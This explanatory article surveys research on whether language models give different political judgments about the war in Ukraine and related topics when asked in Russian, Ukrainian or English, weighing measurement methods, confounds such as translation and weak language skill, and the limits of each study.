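# Do language models give different political judgments in Russian than in English?

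## What counts as a different political judgment, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and most can answer in dozens of languages, including Russian. Since about 2023, researchers have been asking the same models the same political questions in several languages and finding that the answers sometimes differ. The Russian comparisons are mostly about the war in Ukraine, while fewer cover borders, history and political leaders. One common explanation for the differences is that models learned Russian partly from Russian state-controlled media.

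The prompt language is the language in which a model is asked a question. The language gap is the difference between a model's answers to the same question when only the prompt language changes. Cross-lingual consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same answer in different languages, whether or not that answer is right.

### How one model comes to answer in many languages

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly web pages. The amount of text varies greatly by language. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a multilingual model for analysing text rather than chatting, gives a full count in tokens, the word fragments that models process: 4.12 trillion for English, 142 billion for Russian and 57 billion for Ukrainian. English has about 29 times as many tokens as Russian, and Russian has about two and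 a half times as many as Ukrainian. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian matters because several studies compare Russian with Ukrainian rather than with English.

Few chatbot developers publish such counts, and the shares that are public vary widely. Multilingual data makes up 4% of the pretraining text for the trillion-parameter model described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). The model's developers found that lower-quality Slavic text could considerably hurt its scores in English and Chinese, which is a reason to keep the share small. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set aside about 40% of the text for languages other than English, which they presented as a much larger proportion than usual. Russian is the largest of those other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large filtered collection of non-English web pages for training, contains about 699 million documents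 in Russian and 636 million in Mandarin.

Russian-language text comes from many countries and includes both support for and criticism of the Russian state. Millions of people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Israel and Germany speak Russian. Ukrainian news sites publish Russian editions, and Russian journalists in exile run outlets that are fiercely critical of the Kremlin. The Runet, the Russian-language part of the web, includes all of these alongside state-controlled media, whose editorial line a government controls. Knowing that a model learned from a lot of Russian text is therefore not enough to predict which way its Russian answers will lean.

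Language models also share some internal representations across languages. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and only afterwards did the model put the result into the language of the question. The sharing is incomplete, however. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language. In all 32 comparisons, the second language changed how the model arranged English concepts, and the change was larger than the differences between English-only models that started from different random seeds. Research reviewed in *I play of the cello* (2026) suggests that shared representations may also lean towards English, or whichever language dominates the training data.

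Whether a model seems to "think in English" and translate depends on how its intermediate states are examined. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) found a good deal of English when they converted these states directly into words through the model's own output vocabulary. They found much less when they compared the positions of the same states with positions typical of each language. For political questions, it is safe to infer only that a Russian answer can contain both claims the model learned from English text and associations peculiar to Russian text.

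The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on a smaller set of examples to shape its tone, its caution and how it handles controversy. These example sets "remain overwhelmingly English-centric", according to *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026), so even-handedness learned in English may carry over only partly to Russian. Some of it does carry over, though. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which measured bias towards politicians, countries and companies, found that instruction-tuned models varied less across languages than base models, which have not been fine-tuned.

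### Four ways in which two answers can differ

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, once in English and once in Russian, about Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014. The answers may differ on facts that anyone can check, such as whether Russian soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula or local volunteers did so on their own.

Answers in the two languages may also differ in how much they agree with an opinion. Given the statement "Russia was justified in taking Crimea", the model may disagree strongly in English and mildly in Russian without making a factual error in either language. Answers can also differ in framing, the choice of words and emphasis. "Annexation" and "reunification" refer to the same event, and an answer that opens with the referendum of March 2014 leaves a different impression from one that opens with the troops. Framing is state-aligned when it matches a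 government's account of events, whether or not the answer contains a false statement. Finally, the model may answer in one language and decline in the other.

A model may show one of these differences without the others. It can get every fact right in Russian and still use the Russian government's vocabulary, and a model that declines to answer has not endorsed anyone. A study that measures only one of the four differences supports conclusions only about that one.

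### The instruments

The simplest measure is an agreement score. The researcher asks the model to rate a statement, say from 0 for complete disagreement to 10 for complete agreement, and subtracts the average English score from the average Russian one. Scores are easy to collect, so researchers can compare many languages, as in Chupilkin's audit on the war in Ukraine, which covered 112. Scores show the direction and size of a gap but not the reasons behind each number. Comparing them also assumes that a 6 means the same in both languages. Survey researchers have long known that groups of people use the same scale differently, and a model may also use it differently in Russian and English.

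In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of two positions instead of a point on a scale, such as yes or no, or one claimant or the other in a territorial dispute. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss federal referendums to leading models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's official information booklets in each language. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, and Mistral's model did so on 50%. These percentages mean little unless one knows how lopsided the answers are, because a model that usually votes the same way will often match itself by chance. Mistral's model voted no on 83% of the proposals in German. A model that voted no at that rate in every language, with no connection between its four votes, would still match itself on about 48% of the referendums.

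Forced choice also hides a model's reluctance to answer. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the voting analysis because it refused to answer 98% of the questions in the main German condition. If it had refused in only one language, a table of yes and no votes would not have shown the most important difference.

Questionnaires combine many such items into a position on a map. The best known is the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers give two scores from −10 to 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and workable way to compare many models, but acknowledges that it cannot capture the richness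 of an open answer. The test also has little to do with Russia, so a model could get the same scores in Russian and English and still give very different answers about who started the war.

The heaviest criticism came from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They gave ten models, all now old, the 62 statements and the four options without ordering them to choose. Four models never picked a valid option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Many models did choose when ordered to, but their choices were unstable. Replacing one neutral phrasing of the question with another moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same map. When told to take a clear stance in free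 text, GPT-3.5 mostly rejected 19 of the 62 statements after mostly accepting them in the multiple-choice format.

Newer studies get fewer invalid answers, largely because they ask for a single digit and cut off anything longer. This format still forces the model to answer. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) got a usable digit from all but one of 3,712 completed requests.

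Their study is nonetheless the most careful test of whether a questionnaire gives comparable results across languages, here English, Spanish and French. They put each statement separately to five models, four times in each language. All five stayed on the economic left in every language, but their positions shifted, in no common direction. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the economic right than in English, Mistral Large scored 1.7 points further left, and Qwen-2.5 did not move. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order when Spanish or French replaced English, though some of those pairs were almost level in English. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers 14 languages, reports typical shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The models in that test also played political roles, and a model in a left-libertarian role stayed near the left-libertarian corner in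 every language. The paper concludes that language disturbs the measurement, which does not prove that the model reasons differently about politics.

Open text avoids most of these constraints. The researcher gives the model requests like those users make, then codes the answers, sorting them into categories by written rules. Lim and Röttger (2026) did this for English and Chinese in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They drew 60 political issues from 13,374 news articles: 30 about the United States, taken from Chinese coverage, and 30 about China, taken from American coverage. They put each issue, in three framings, into 100 templates modelled on real requests for writing help, such as a letter to one's boss or an outline for a report, which made 36,000 prompts across the two languages. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 each answered every prompt once. A model judge, a language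 model that scores other models' answers, then gave each text one of six labels: only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, only critical, or refusal.

On issues concerning China, the share of favourable texts from GPT-4o-mini rose from 11% in English to 31% in Chinese, and the share of critical ones fell from 33% to 18%. DeepSeek-V3's favourable share rose by a similar amount, from 16% to 38%. The American issues serve as a control. GPT-4o-mini also wrote a little more favourably about the United States in Chinese (27% against 22%), so part of its shift on China may reflect a more favourable tone in Chinese generally, unrelated to politics. Such a tone cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 became more critical of the United States in Chinese, from 19% to 30%. A Russian-language audit that covered only Russia could not distinguish these two patterns.

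Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of the prompt language with that of the model's country of origin. They measured the distance between two sets of labels, which is zero when the sets are identical. Language had a slightly larger effect on average (0.066) than country of origin (0.056). The design resembles ordinary use and covers both stance and refusal. However, its labels are coarse, so two texts labeled neutral may frame the issue quite differently. It also provides no evidence about causes, because the researchers could not see the models' training data.

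Blinded comparison of paired answers can detect smaller differences. The researcher translates the Russian answer and the English answer into one language, removes signs of their origin, shuffles the order and asks a judge which is friendlier to, say, the Russian government. If the answers don't differ by language in this respect, the judge should choose the Russian one about half the time. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses paired comparison to study a different question. A model judge chose the more useful of two answers, one from a model with safety training and one from the same model without it. The training reduced usefulness more in most of the non-English languages than in English. For political questions, the method is limited because it measures only relative differences. If the judge consistently chose the Russian answers, this would show that they are friendlier to Moscow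 than the English ones, but not whether either is accurate or fair. Translation may also remove the wording that made the answers differ.

### What can create a false gap

Translation is the most obvious source of trouble. For example, "in Ukraine" can be translated into Russian as *na Ukraine* or *v Ukraine*. Russian normally uses *v* for countries and *na* for islands and some regions. *Na Ukraine* is the older usage, and Russian officials and state media prefer it. The Ukrainian government asked for *v* after independence, and many Russian-language outlets outside Russia use it. Many ordinary speakers say *na* from habit and don't mean anything by it. But a translator has to choose one, and because models learn which words tend to appear together, either choice may influence the kind of text a model produces. If the answers change, the cause may be the preposition rather than the Russian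 language in general. Running the Russian prompt with each preposition can test for this.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran this kind of check on whole questionnaires. When they replaced the official Spanish and French versions with fresh machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. Rewording the questions within each language changed the results more. GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points to the economic right in Spanish disappeared, and four of the five models now moved clearly to the left. The size of a shift also depends on the study's design. Six months earlier, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) had averaged each model's answers over a neutral condition and five Argentine political roles, which put the same GPT-3.5 shift at about 1.0 point. There is therefore good evidence that answers to the questionnaire depend on language, but much weaker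 evidence for the size of any particular shift.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) avoids translating prompts by keeping every request in English and changing only the language the model is told to reply in. This isolates the effect of the answer's language, but it leaves out any effect of the question's language, which is the one at issue for someone who types in Russian.

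Weaker skill in a language can also look like a political difference. A model that misses a negation will agree with a statement it would otherwise reject, and one with a limited vocabulary may sound vague where its English answer is firm. This is probably a small problem for the strongest current models in Russian, but it is a larger one for small models and for comparisons involving Ukrainian. Asking equally difficult nonpolitical questions in both languages gives some idea of how much of an apparent political difference skill could explain.

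A model judge can introduce errors of its own, since it may read Russian and English text differently. Lim and Röttger tested six candidate judges against 500 answers that people had labelled. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, out of a perfect 1. The similar scores are somewhat reassuring, but they could also occur if the judge's mistakes were too favourable in one language and too critical in the other, which would bias the comparison.

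Answers also vary by chance, because developers usually let models choose their words with some randomness. Researchers can switch most of this off, as Lim and Röttger did, but then they see only one of the answers that users might get. Asking the same question many times with the randomness left on shows how much the answers vary. OptimismBench (2026) asked 17 models for forecasts, ten times each in six languages, and found far larger differences between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points) than between languages within a model (1.5 points). The questions were not political, but the result shows that differences between languages can be small compared with other variation.

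To see why the spread matters, suppose two models each rate the statement "Western countries should lift their sanctions on Russia" from 0 to 10, five times in each language.

| Invented data | English runs | Russian runs | Language gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 1, 6, 3, 5, 2 | 7, 2, 5, 3, 5 | 1.0 | 1.27 |

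Both models average 3.4 in English and 4.4 in Russian. The standard error estimates how much this gap would vary by chance from one set of runs to the next. It is the square root of the sum of the two languages' variances, each divided by its number of runs. For Model A that is the square root of 0.3/5 + 0.3/5, or 0.35, and the gap is almost three times as large. For Model B the gap is smaller than its standard error, and another five runs could easily reverse it.

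Model A's gap has passed one test, but it could still depend on how the statement is worded. Suppose the researcher rewords the English statement as "Western countries should end their sanctions on Russia" and the English average rises to 4.2. Changing the English wording alone has closed most of the gap with the Russian figure, so the original gap can no longer be counted as an effect of the language.

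## How far do ratings of the war in Ukraine change with the language?

In September 2026 Chupilkin asked three models from American companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate twenty statements about the war in 112 languages. The statements form ten pairs, each giving a Russia-leaning and a Ukraine-leaning view of the same topic. In one pair, one statement calls Western sanctions on Russia an unjustified response to the war and the other calls them justified. In another, one statement says that Western military aid has done more to prolong the war, and the other says that it has done more to improve the prospects for a lasting peace. Other pairs concern sovereignty over Crimea in a fair settlement and whether Ukraine must accept limits on its alliances.

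Each of the three models scored its agreement with each of the 20 statements ten times in each of the 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores. Chupilkin sent each request as a single message with no background instructions and left the models' randomness at its default setting. The count of 112 includes Mandarin twice, in simplified and traditional characters, and Norwegian twice, once for each of its written standards.

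### From scores to a balance

Chupilkin reduces the scores for each language to one number:

balance = mean agreement with the pro-Russian statements − mean agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

A negative balance means the model's ratings favour Ukraine, and a positive balance means they favour Russia. Suppose a model has rated the two statements about sanctions ten times each in three languages, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The average scores below are invented.

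| Invented data | "Sanctions are unjustified" | "Sanctions are justified" | Balance on this topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| Language B | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| Language C | 35 | 65 | −30 |

In Language B the model agrees ten points more with every statement. A study that used only the pro-Russian statement would report this as a shift towards Moscow. The main advantage of pairing the statements is that the subtraction cancels the extra agreement, so the balance stays at −60.

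The subtraction does not correct for the change in Language C, where every score has moved halfway towards 50. The model may be less certain in that language, or it may understand the language poorly and give cautious answers near 50. In both cases the balance halves, and its answers look more favourable to Russia in Language C than in Language A.

Chupilkin averages the ten topics to get a model's overall balance in a language, then averages the three models to get the balance for that language. The two statements on sanctions are opposites, so a consistent model that gives one 80 should give the other about 20. But a model can give both statements about Crimea low scores, for instance on the grounds that a fair settlement could leave the question of sovereignty open. Two low scores then produce a balance near zero, as two middling scores would.

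### Russian is close to the average and Ukrainian is the extreme

The balance was negative in every language, so on average over the ten topics the models sided with Ukraine in Russian too. How strongly they did so varied a great deal.

| Prompt language | Balance | Difference from Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 | −25.52 |
| Swedish | −53.87 | −8.90 |
| *Mean across countries* | −47.92 | −2.95 |
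| Russian | −44.97 | 0 |
| Mandarin | −42.72 | +2.25 |
| Sango | −27.31 | +17.66 |

The models' ratings differ widely between Russian and Ukrainian. If the difference is split evenly between pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements, the models rated a typical pro-Russian statement about 13 points higher in Russian than in Ukrainian, and a typical pro-Ukrainian statement about 13 points lower.

When the other languages are included, Ukrainian looks more unusual than Russian. It lies about 23 points from the mean across countries, compared with 3 points for Russian. The models were slightly more favourable to Russia in Mandarin than in Russian, and much more so in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic. Comparing only Russian and Ukrainian could therefore give the misleading impression that using Russian makes the models favour Moscow.

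The mean is a reference point, not necessarily the neutral answer. Each country gets the average balance of its official languages and counts equally, regardless of its population or how many of its people use chatbots. Languages that are official in many countries, such as English, French, Spanish and Arabic, therefore count many times. Russian looks moderately friendly to Moscow when compared with Swedish instead of the mean, by about 9 points.

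English was one of the 112 languages in Chupilkin's audit, but the text of the paper gives no score for it, so there is no published figure for the gap between Russian and English. Readers can't work out the gap from the mean across countries either, because it mixes English with many other languages. Chupilkin says the data will go into a public repository, and the gap should then take a few minutes to calculate.

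A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language compares Russian with English directly, but it measures how far models repeat Russian talking points rather than how they rate the war. The institute, which the Estonian government funds, worked with Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, they put 75 questions on 14 Russian narratives to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. Some questions were neutral, some contained a false assumption, and some were meant to manipulate the model into producing misinformation. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points.

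Many models resisted Russian propaganda narratives much less when questioned in Russian, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), which drew on Propastop's account. Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier Gemini model than the one in Chupilkin's audit, scored significantly lower in Russian than in English. So did two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Step 3.5 Flash. The article does not give the size of these gaps.

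This is good evidence that some models answer differently in Russian than in English. It is weaker evidence that their opinions differ, because models score higher for actively pushing back, so a vague answer in Russian could lose points without favouring the Kremlin. The benchmark also cannot detect answers that err in Ukraine's favour, because all the questions target Russian narratives.

### Does propaganda in the training text explain the pattern?

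Chupilkin compared the balance for each country with three outside measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The balance had a correlation of 0.569 with favourable public views of Russia, 0.384 with a lack of support for Ukraine in United Nations votes, and −0.707 with aid to Ukraine. Countries where the models gave more Russia-leaning answers in the local languages tended to have publics that thought better of Russia and governments that sent Ukraine less aid. Squaring the correlations shows that the balance shares about half of its variation with aid, a third with public opinion and 15% with UN votes.

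The broad pattern appeared in all three models, and it remained when Chupilkin removed any one of the ten pairs of statements. It is therefore unlikely to result from one company's model or one badly chosen topic.

Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may be shaping the text that models learn from. This is reasonable, and in a related finding, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. But Chupilkin did not trace any training text, and several other explanations would produce much the same correlations.

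One possible explanation is that the training text reflects what people in each country think. If most writers in some language regarded the war as a distant quarrel between Russia and the West, a model trained on their newspapers and forum posts would probably give more Russia-leaning answers in that language, even if no government had planted any of that text. Public opinion and the model's answers would correlate because both come from the same population. Propaganda may have influenced that opinion, but we can't tell from the correlation whether it did.

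The propaganda explanation does not fit the results in Russian well. Russia's state media publish a great deal in Russian, so if the volume of such text determined the ratings, those given in Russian should be among the most favourable to Moscow. Instead, they are near the mean for all languages. Critical writing on the Russian-language internet may offset the state's output, or what the models learned in English may carry over.

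The wording of the prompts may also affect the scores. The statements on sanctions refer to "the war in Ukraine", and in 2022 the Russian authorities told news outlets not to call the invasion a war. A faithful Russian translation therefore sounds more like independent journalism than state television, and this could steer a model towards the independent outlets' account. Nobody has tested whether using the official phrase "special military operation" instead would change the scores.

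Training after pretraining is another possible source. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), Bladon and Bent compared seven open-weight base models with their chat versions, using forced choices about 28 pairs of countries. They concluded that geopolitical bias begins in this later training and that the prompt language amplifies it. At six of the seven companies, the later training moved the model in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. Bladon and Bent tested English, French and Chinese, so their result may not hold for Russian, but it suggests that the models' general lean towards Ukraine and the differences between languages could have separate causes. Chupilkin tested only finished models, so that study cannot show at what stage either arose.

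#### Weak languages may look friendlier to Russia

The most serious rival explanation, at least for the smaller languages, is that models may give more middling scores in languages they understand badly, as Language C illustrates. Every balance in the audit is negative, so a move towards the middle always looks like a move towards Russia. Halving the Swedish balance, for example, gives −26.9, almost exactly the balance for Sango. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has shown that it happened.

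Sango shows how hard the two explanations are to separate, because both predict the same balance. The government of the Central African Republic has relied on Russian mercenaries for years, so text in Sango might well favour Russia. But there is also very little Sango on the web, so a model could be giving middling scores because it can barely interpret the question.

The problem also affects the correlations. The countries that send Ukraine the most aid are mostly rich, and many use European languages with plenty of training text. Many poorer countries send none and have official languages that are scarce online. Even if models had the same opinion in every language, middling scores in the scarce ones would create some correlation between aid and the balance. Chupilkin includes checks that leave out Russia and Ukraine, or the countries that use English, French or Spanish, but these do not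 adjust for how well the models know each language.

Uncertain answers could bring a balance close to zero, but only a real change of opinion could push it past zero. The balance did not pass zero in any language in the audit, so the overall results are compatible with uncertainty. Nonpolitical control pairs would test this explanation. If the models also gave middling scores in Sango to the claims that the Earth orbits the Sun and that the Sun orbits the Earth, the low balance on the war would be little evidence of a political difference.

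The models' weaker skill in some languages cannot explain all of these differences, though. Published counts show less training text in Ukrainian than in Russian, yet the ratings in Ukrainian leaned most strongly. If weaker skill had any effect there, it should have narrowed the gap between the ratings in the two languages. The models also handle Russian and Mandarin well, so weak skill is an unconvincing explanation for why ratings in those languages differ from ratings in Swedish.

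#### Translation and planning

Chupilkin translated the statements and checked the translations with automatic methods, and notes that these checks do not independently establish that the versions mean the same thing. Each statement has one fixed version per language, so asking it ten times measures the model's inconsistency but also repeats any mistranslation. Removing one pair of statements at a time would expose a single bad translation, but not a wording choice that recurs throughout the Russian prompts, such as *na Ukraine* or *v Ukraine*.

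The effect of translation is clearer for knowledge than for opinion. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, compares questions written locally with questions translated from English. For some languages, switching between the two changed a model's score by up to 22 points. Ratings of the war may be less sensitive to translation, but differences of 3 or even 9 points between languages are small enough for wording to matter.

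Chupilkin also did not preregister the study, so there is no public record of which comparisons were planned before the scores were collected. This matters more for the correlations, which depend on the choice of countries, languages and outside measures, than for the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, which is large and easy to recompute.

### When models have to pick a side

A forced choice shows whether a model changes sides but, unlike a scale, can't show it leaning less strongly towards Ukraine. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) used forced choices on 24 political issues, including which side is justified in the conflict that began in 2022. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which the paper calls Ollama after the software that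 ran it.

The researchers worded each question in three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. In English, all nine models sided with Ukraine, although Mistral and Llama gave the opposite answer to at least one wording. The researchers then translated the questions into Russian and Ukrainian. Mistral and Llama could not answer the translated questions, but the other seven models sided with Ukraine in both languages.

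Those seven models also kept their stance when the researchers added an argument for Russia, gave arguments for both sides, or reversed the question by asking whether Russia was unjustified.

The models' stances on other issues changed more with the language. Seven of the 24 issues involved countries with different languages, and the models' stances on these reversed between the languages in 36.7% of cases. On the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. According to the paper, models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in, but its result on the war is an exception.

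The effect of language was also less dominant than the paper's summary might suggest. Among the seven models that answered in translation, changing the language altered a stance 30 times, while adding an opposing argument did so 27 times. Language was tested on fewer issues, 18 instead of 24, but for some of them there were two chances to find a change, because Alali and colleagues counted one if the answer in either translation differed from the English answer.

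The stable answers on the war are consistent with Chupilkin's results. If Chupilkin had recorded only which side each balance favoured, the answer would have been Ukraine in all 112 languages, and the 25-point difference between Russian and Ukrainian would not have appeared. Together, the two studies suggest that models give the same overall verdict in Russian as in Ukrainian but express it less strongly. This reading is plausible but not directly tested, because the studies used different models. Factual accuracy, which neither study measured, was the subject of the Policy Genome audit. Its author described in the Kyiv Independent putting seven questions about the war to six models in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

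The example of the Russian question that Alali and colleagues print also appears to be a mistranslation. In English and Ukrainian, the question is which side "is justified". The Russian version omits the word for "justified" and uses the verb *vystupila*, so it means something like "Which side came forward in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine?" The Russian word for Russia is also misspelled in the list of options. Because of a technical fault, the Russian version came from Microsoft's Azure translation service and the Ukrainian one from Google Translate.

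An answer of "Ukraine" to the printed question is not clearly a judgment about who is justified, though the models may have guessed the intended meaning and the other two Russian wordings may have been sound. Labelling is a smaller concern. The researchers translated the answers into English, used Llama 3 8B to identify the stance, and used Grok-3-mini to check the labels. People reviewed 60 of the labels and found 58 correct. That review could not reveal a fault in the question, which a Russian speaker would have noticed at once.

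## Do longer answers in Russian take up the Russian state's framing?

A chatbot asked about the war usually answers in several paragraphs rather than with a score out of 100, and those paragraphs can favour one side without containing a false statement. News coverage can do the same. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that, on Crimea's 2014 referendum, Russian state media stress the turnout and the vote for "reunification", while Ukrainian state media stress the breach of international law.

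Even grammar can tilt an account of the war. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counts English phrases in what four models wrote about it. "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, and the reverse, in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, six times. Both sentences could be true on the same day. The models also wrote "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and never wrote "if Ukraine succeeds". The study uses prediction markets, where many questions ask whether Russia will capture a particular town, which may explain part of the imbalance.

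Numerical ratings miss this kind of tilt. Klynina's *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tests open-weight models in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and uses probabilities to rule out answers that are "nominally balanced but asymmetrically framed".

### One document, two analyses

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, studied framing directly by having ChatGPT 5.2 analyse one political document in Russian and in Ukrainian. The document was a joint statement that dozens of Ukrainian NGOs, think tanks and activists issued in May 2019, within days of Volodymyr Zelensky's inauguration as president. It set out "red lines" that the new government was not to cross, such as making territorial concessions to Russia, delaying integration with NATO and the European Union, returning PrivatBank to the oligarch Ihor Kolomoisky, or restoring access to Russian social networks.

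Readers may see the signatories of such a statement as watchdogs doing their job, or as unelected activists constraining a president who had just won 73% of the vote. Russian state media favour the second view and often call Western-funded NGOs in Ukraine "grant-eaters".

In January 2026, Smirnov held one conversation in each language through ChatGPT's ordinary web interface. Both began with a link to the English version of the statement. Smirnov then asked ChatGPT to translate the statement, analyse its political meaning, and describe the signatories, their interests and how the statement differed from typical civil society appeals.

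ChatGPT got the same basic facts right in both languages. It dated the statement to May 2019, gave Zelensky's share of the vote, and identified the signatories as NGOs, think tanks and activists from the period after the 2014 revolution. It also correctly reported that no trade unions or business associations had signed, and that the text addressed foreign as well as Ukrainian readers. But it described the document and its signatories very differently in the two languages, as these phrases in Smirnov's English translation show.

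| Subject | Answer in Russian | Answer in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The document | "manifesto of limited sovereignty of the elected authority" | "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |
| The signatories | "quasi-elite" | "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| Their role | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint from below" |
| Their place in politics | "alternative center of legitimacy" | "role of co-governance" |

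ChatGPT also used Zelensky's election with 73% of the vote to support different judgments. In Russian, it contrasted this result with the signatories' influence, which was "not based on elections", and concluded that they put their own values above the voters' mandate. In Ukrainian, it described "a collision of two sources of legitimacy", the election and the revolution of 2014.

Smirnov concludes that language mainly affected evaluation, not factual accuracy. This is convincing for dates, names and vote shares, but less so for motives. In Russian, ChatGPT said the signatories wanted to keep their access to the state. In Ukrainian, it said they feared that "peaceful populism" could turn into capitulation. Both are factual claims that interviews or internal correspondence could support or undermine. A list of shared facts also cannot show which facts ChatGPT left out in one language.

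ChatGPT's Ukrainian answer was milder, but it still called the signatories an elite and listed "their own role in politics" among the interests they were protecting. Smirnov's summary contrasts "institutional self-interest" in Russian with "value-political interest" in Ukrainian, which makes the two answers look further apart on this point than they were. Some of the terms it contrasts are nearly synonyms, such as "guardian of ideological course" in Russian and "guarantors of the course" in Ukrainian.

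The overall verdicts differ more clearly. In Russian, ChatGPT said the statement was meant to confine the new government to an "ideological corridor", not to defend democracy. In Ukrainian, it called the statement a classic example of restraint from below and said it was not an attack by the opposition.

### How much two conversations can show

ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, so a second Russian conversation might have been milder. If language made no difference and ChatGPT wrote a harsh analysis half the time and a mild one otherwise, one conversation in each language would still produce a harsh Russian answer and a mild Ukrainian one a quarter of the time. If Smirnov had held ten conversations in each language, chance alone would have made all the Russian answers harsh and all the Ukrainian ones mild only about once in a million tries.

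Smirnov acknowledges the problem and relies on the three requests to provide several observations. But all three came in the same conversation, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once ChatGPT had described the statement with suspicion, it was likely to describe the signatories the same way.

The design also allows other explanations. ChatGPT translated the statement before analysing it, so its analysis could draw on its own Russian or Ukrainian translation as well as the English original. Smirnov cites Levit and colleagues (2025), who found that ChatGPT-4 gave controversial texts a left-wing slant when translating from Hebrew into English and a right-wing slant when translating from English into Hebrew. If something similar happened here, translation may have caused part of the difference. Omitting the translation request would test this. ChatGPT's web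 interface can also search the web, and any Russian or Ukrainian pages it found could have influenced its analysis.

The last request was slightly leading because it asked how the statement differs from typical appeals, which assumes that it does. In both languages, ChatGPT replied that the statement was not an appeal at all. Both conversations used the same wording, so the wording does not explain the gap between the answers, but it may have made both more critical.

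The third version of the paper also covers Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, an automated summary by PulseAugur. Russian prompts tended to produce analyses that questioned the signatories' legitimacy, and Ukrainian prompts produced more supportive ones. The strength of the effect varied between the models, but the summary includes no figures and no indication of which model changed more. Because a second company's model shifted in a similar way, the result is less likely to be due to chance or a quirk of OpenAI's training. Chupilkin cites a sixth version of Smirnov's paper.

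### State framing or ordinary political Russian?

Smirnov argues that the Russian answer matches the Russian state's account of Ukrainian civil society, in which unelected, foreign-backed groups limit the country's sovereignty. The answer does resemble that account, but this does not show that the model learned the argument from state media, because people with no sympathy for the Kremlin also make parts of it.

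The European Council on Foreign Relations, a pro-European think tank that Smirnov quotes, wrote that the NGOs had given Zelensky a list of red lines they had "forbidden him to cross". Some Ukrainian politicians and broadcasters also attacked Western-funded NGOs as unelected. "Limited sovereignty" is also a common Russian name for the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other socialist countries, and critics of Moscow use the term as an accusation. Smirnov does not quote ChatGPT using "grant-eaters" or "foreign agents", the labels most closely associated with Russian state media.

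So the model may have picked up a sceptical style common in Russian political commentary, including commentary hostile to the government. But the model could have written differently in Russian. "Professionalized pro-Western civic elite" translates easily into Russian, and the Ukraine Crisis Media Center published the statement in Russian as well as Ukrainian and English.

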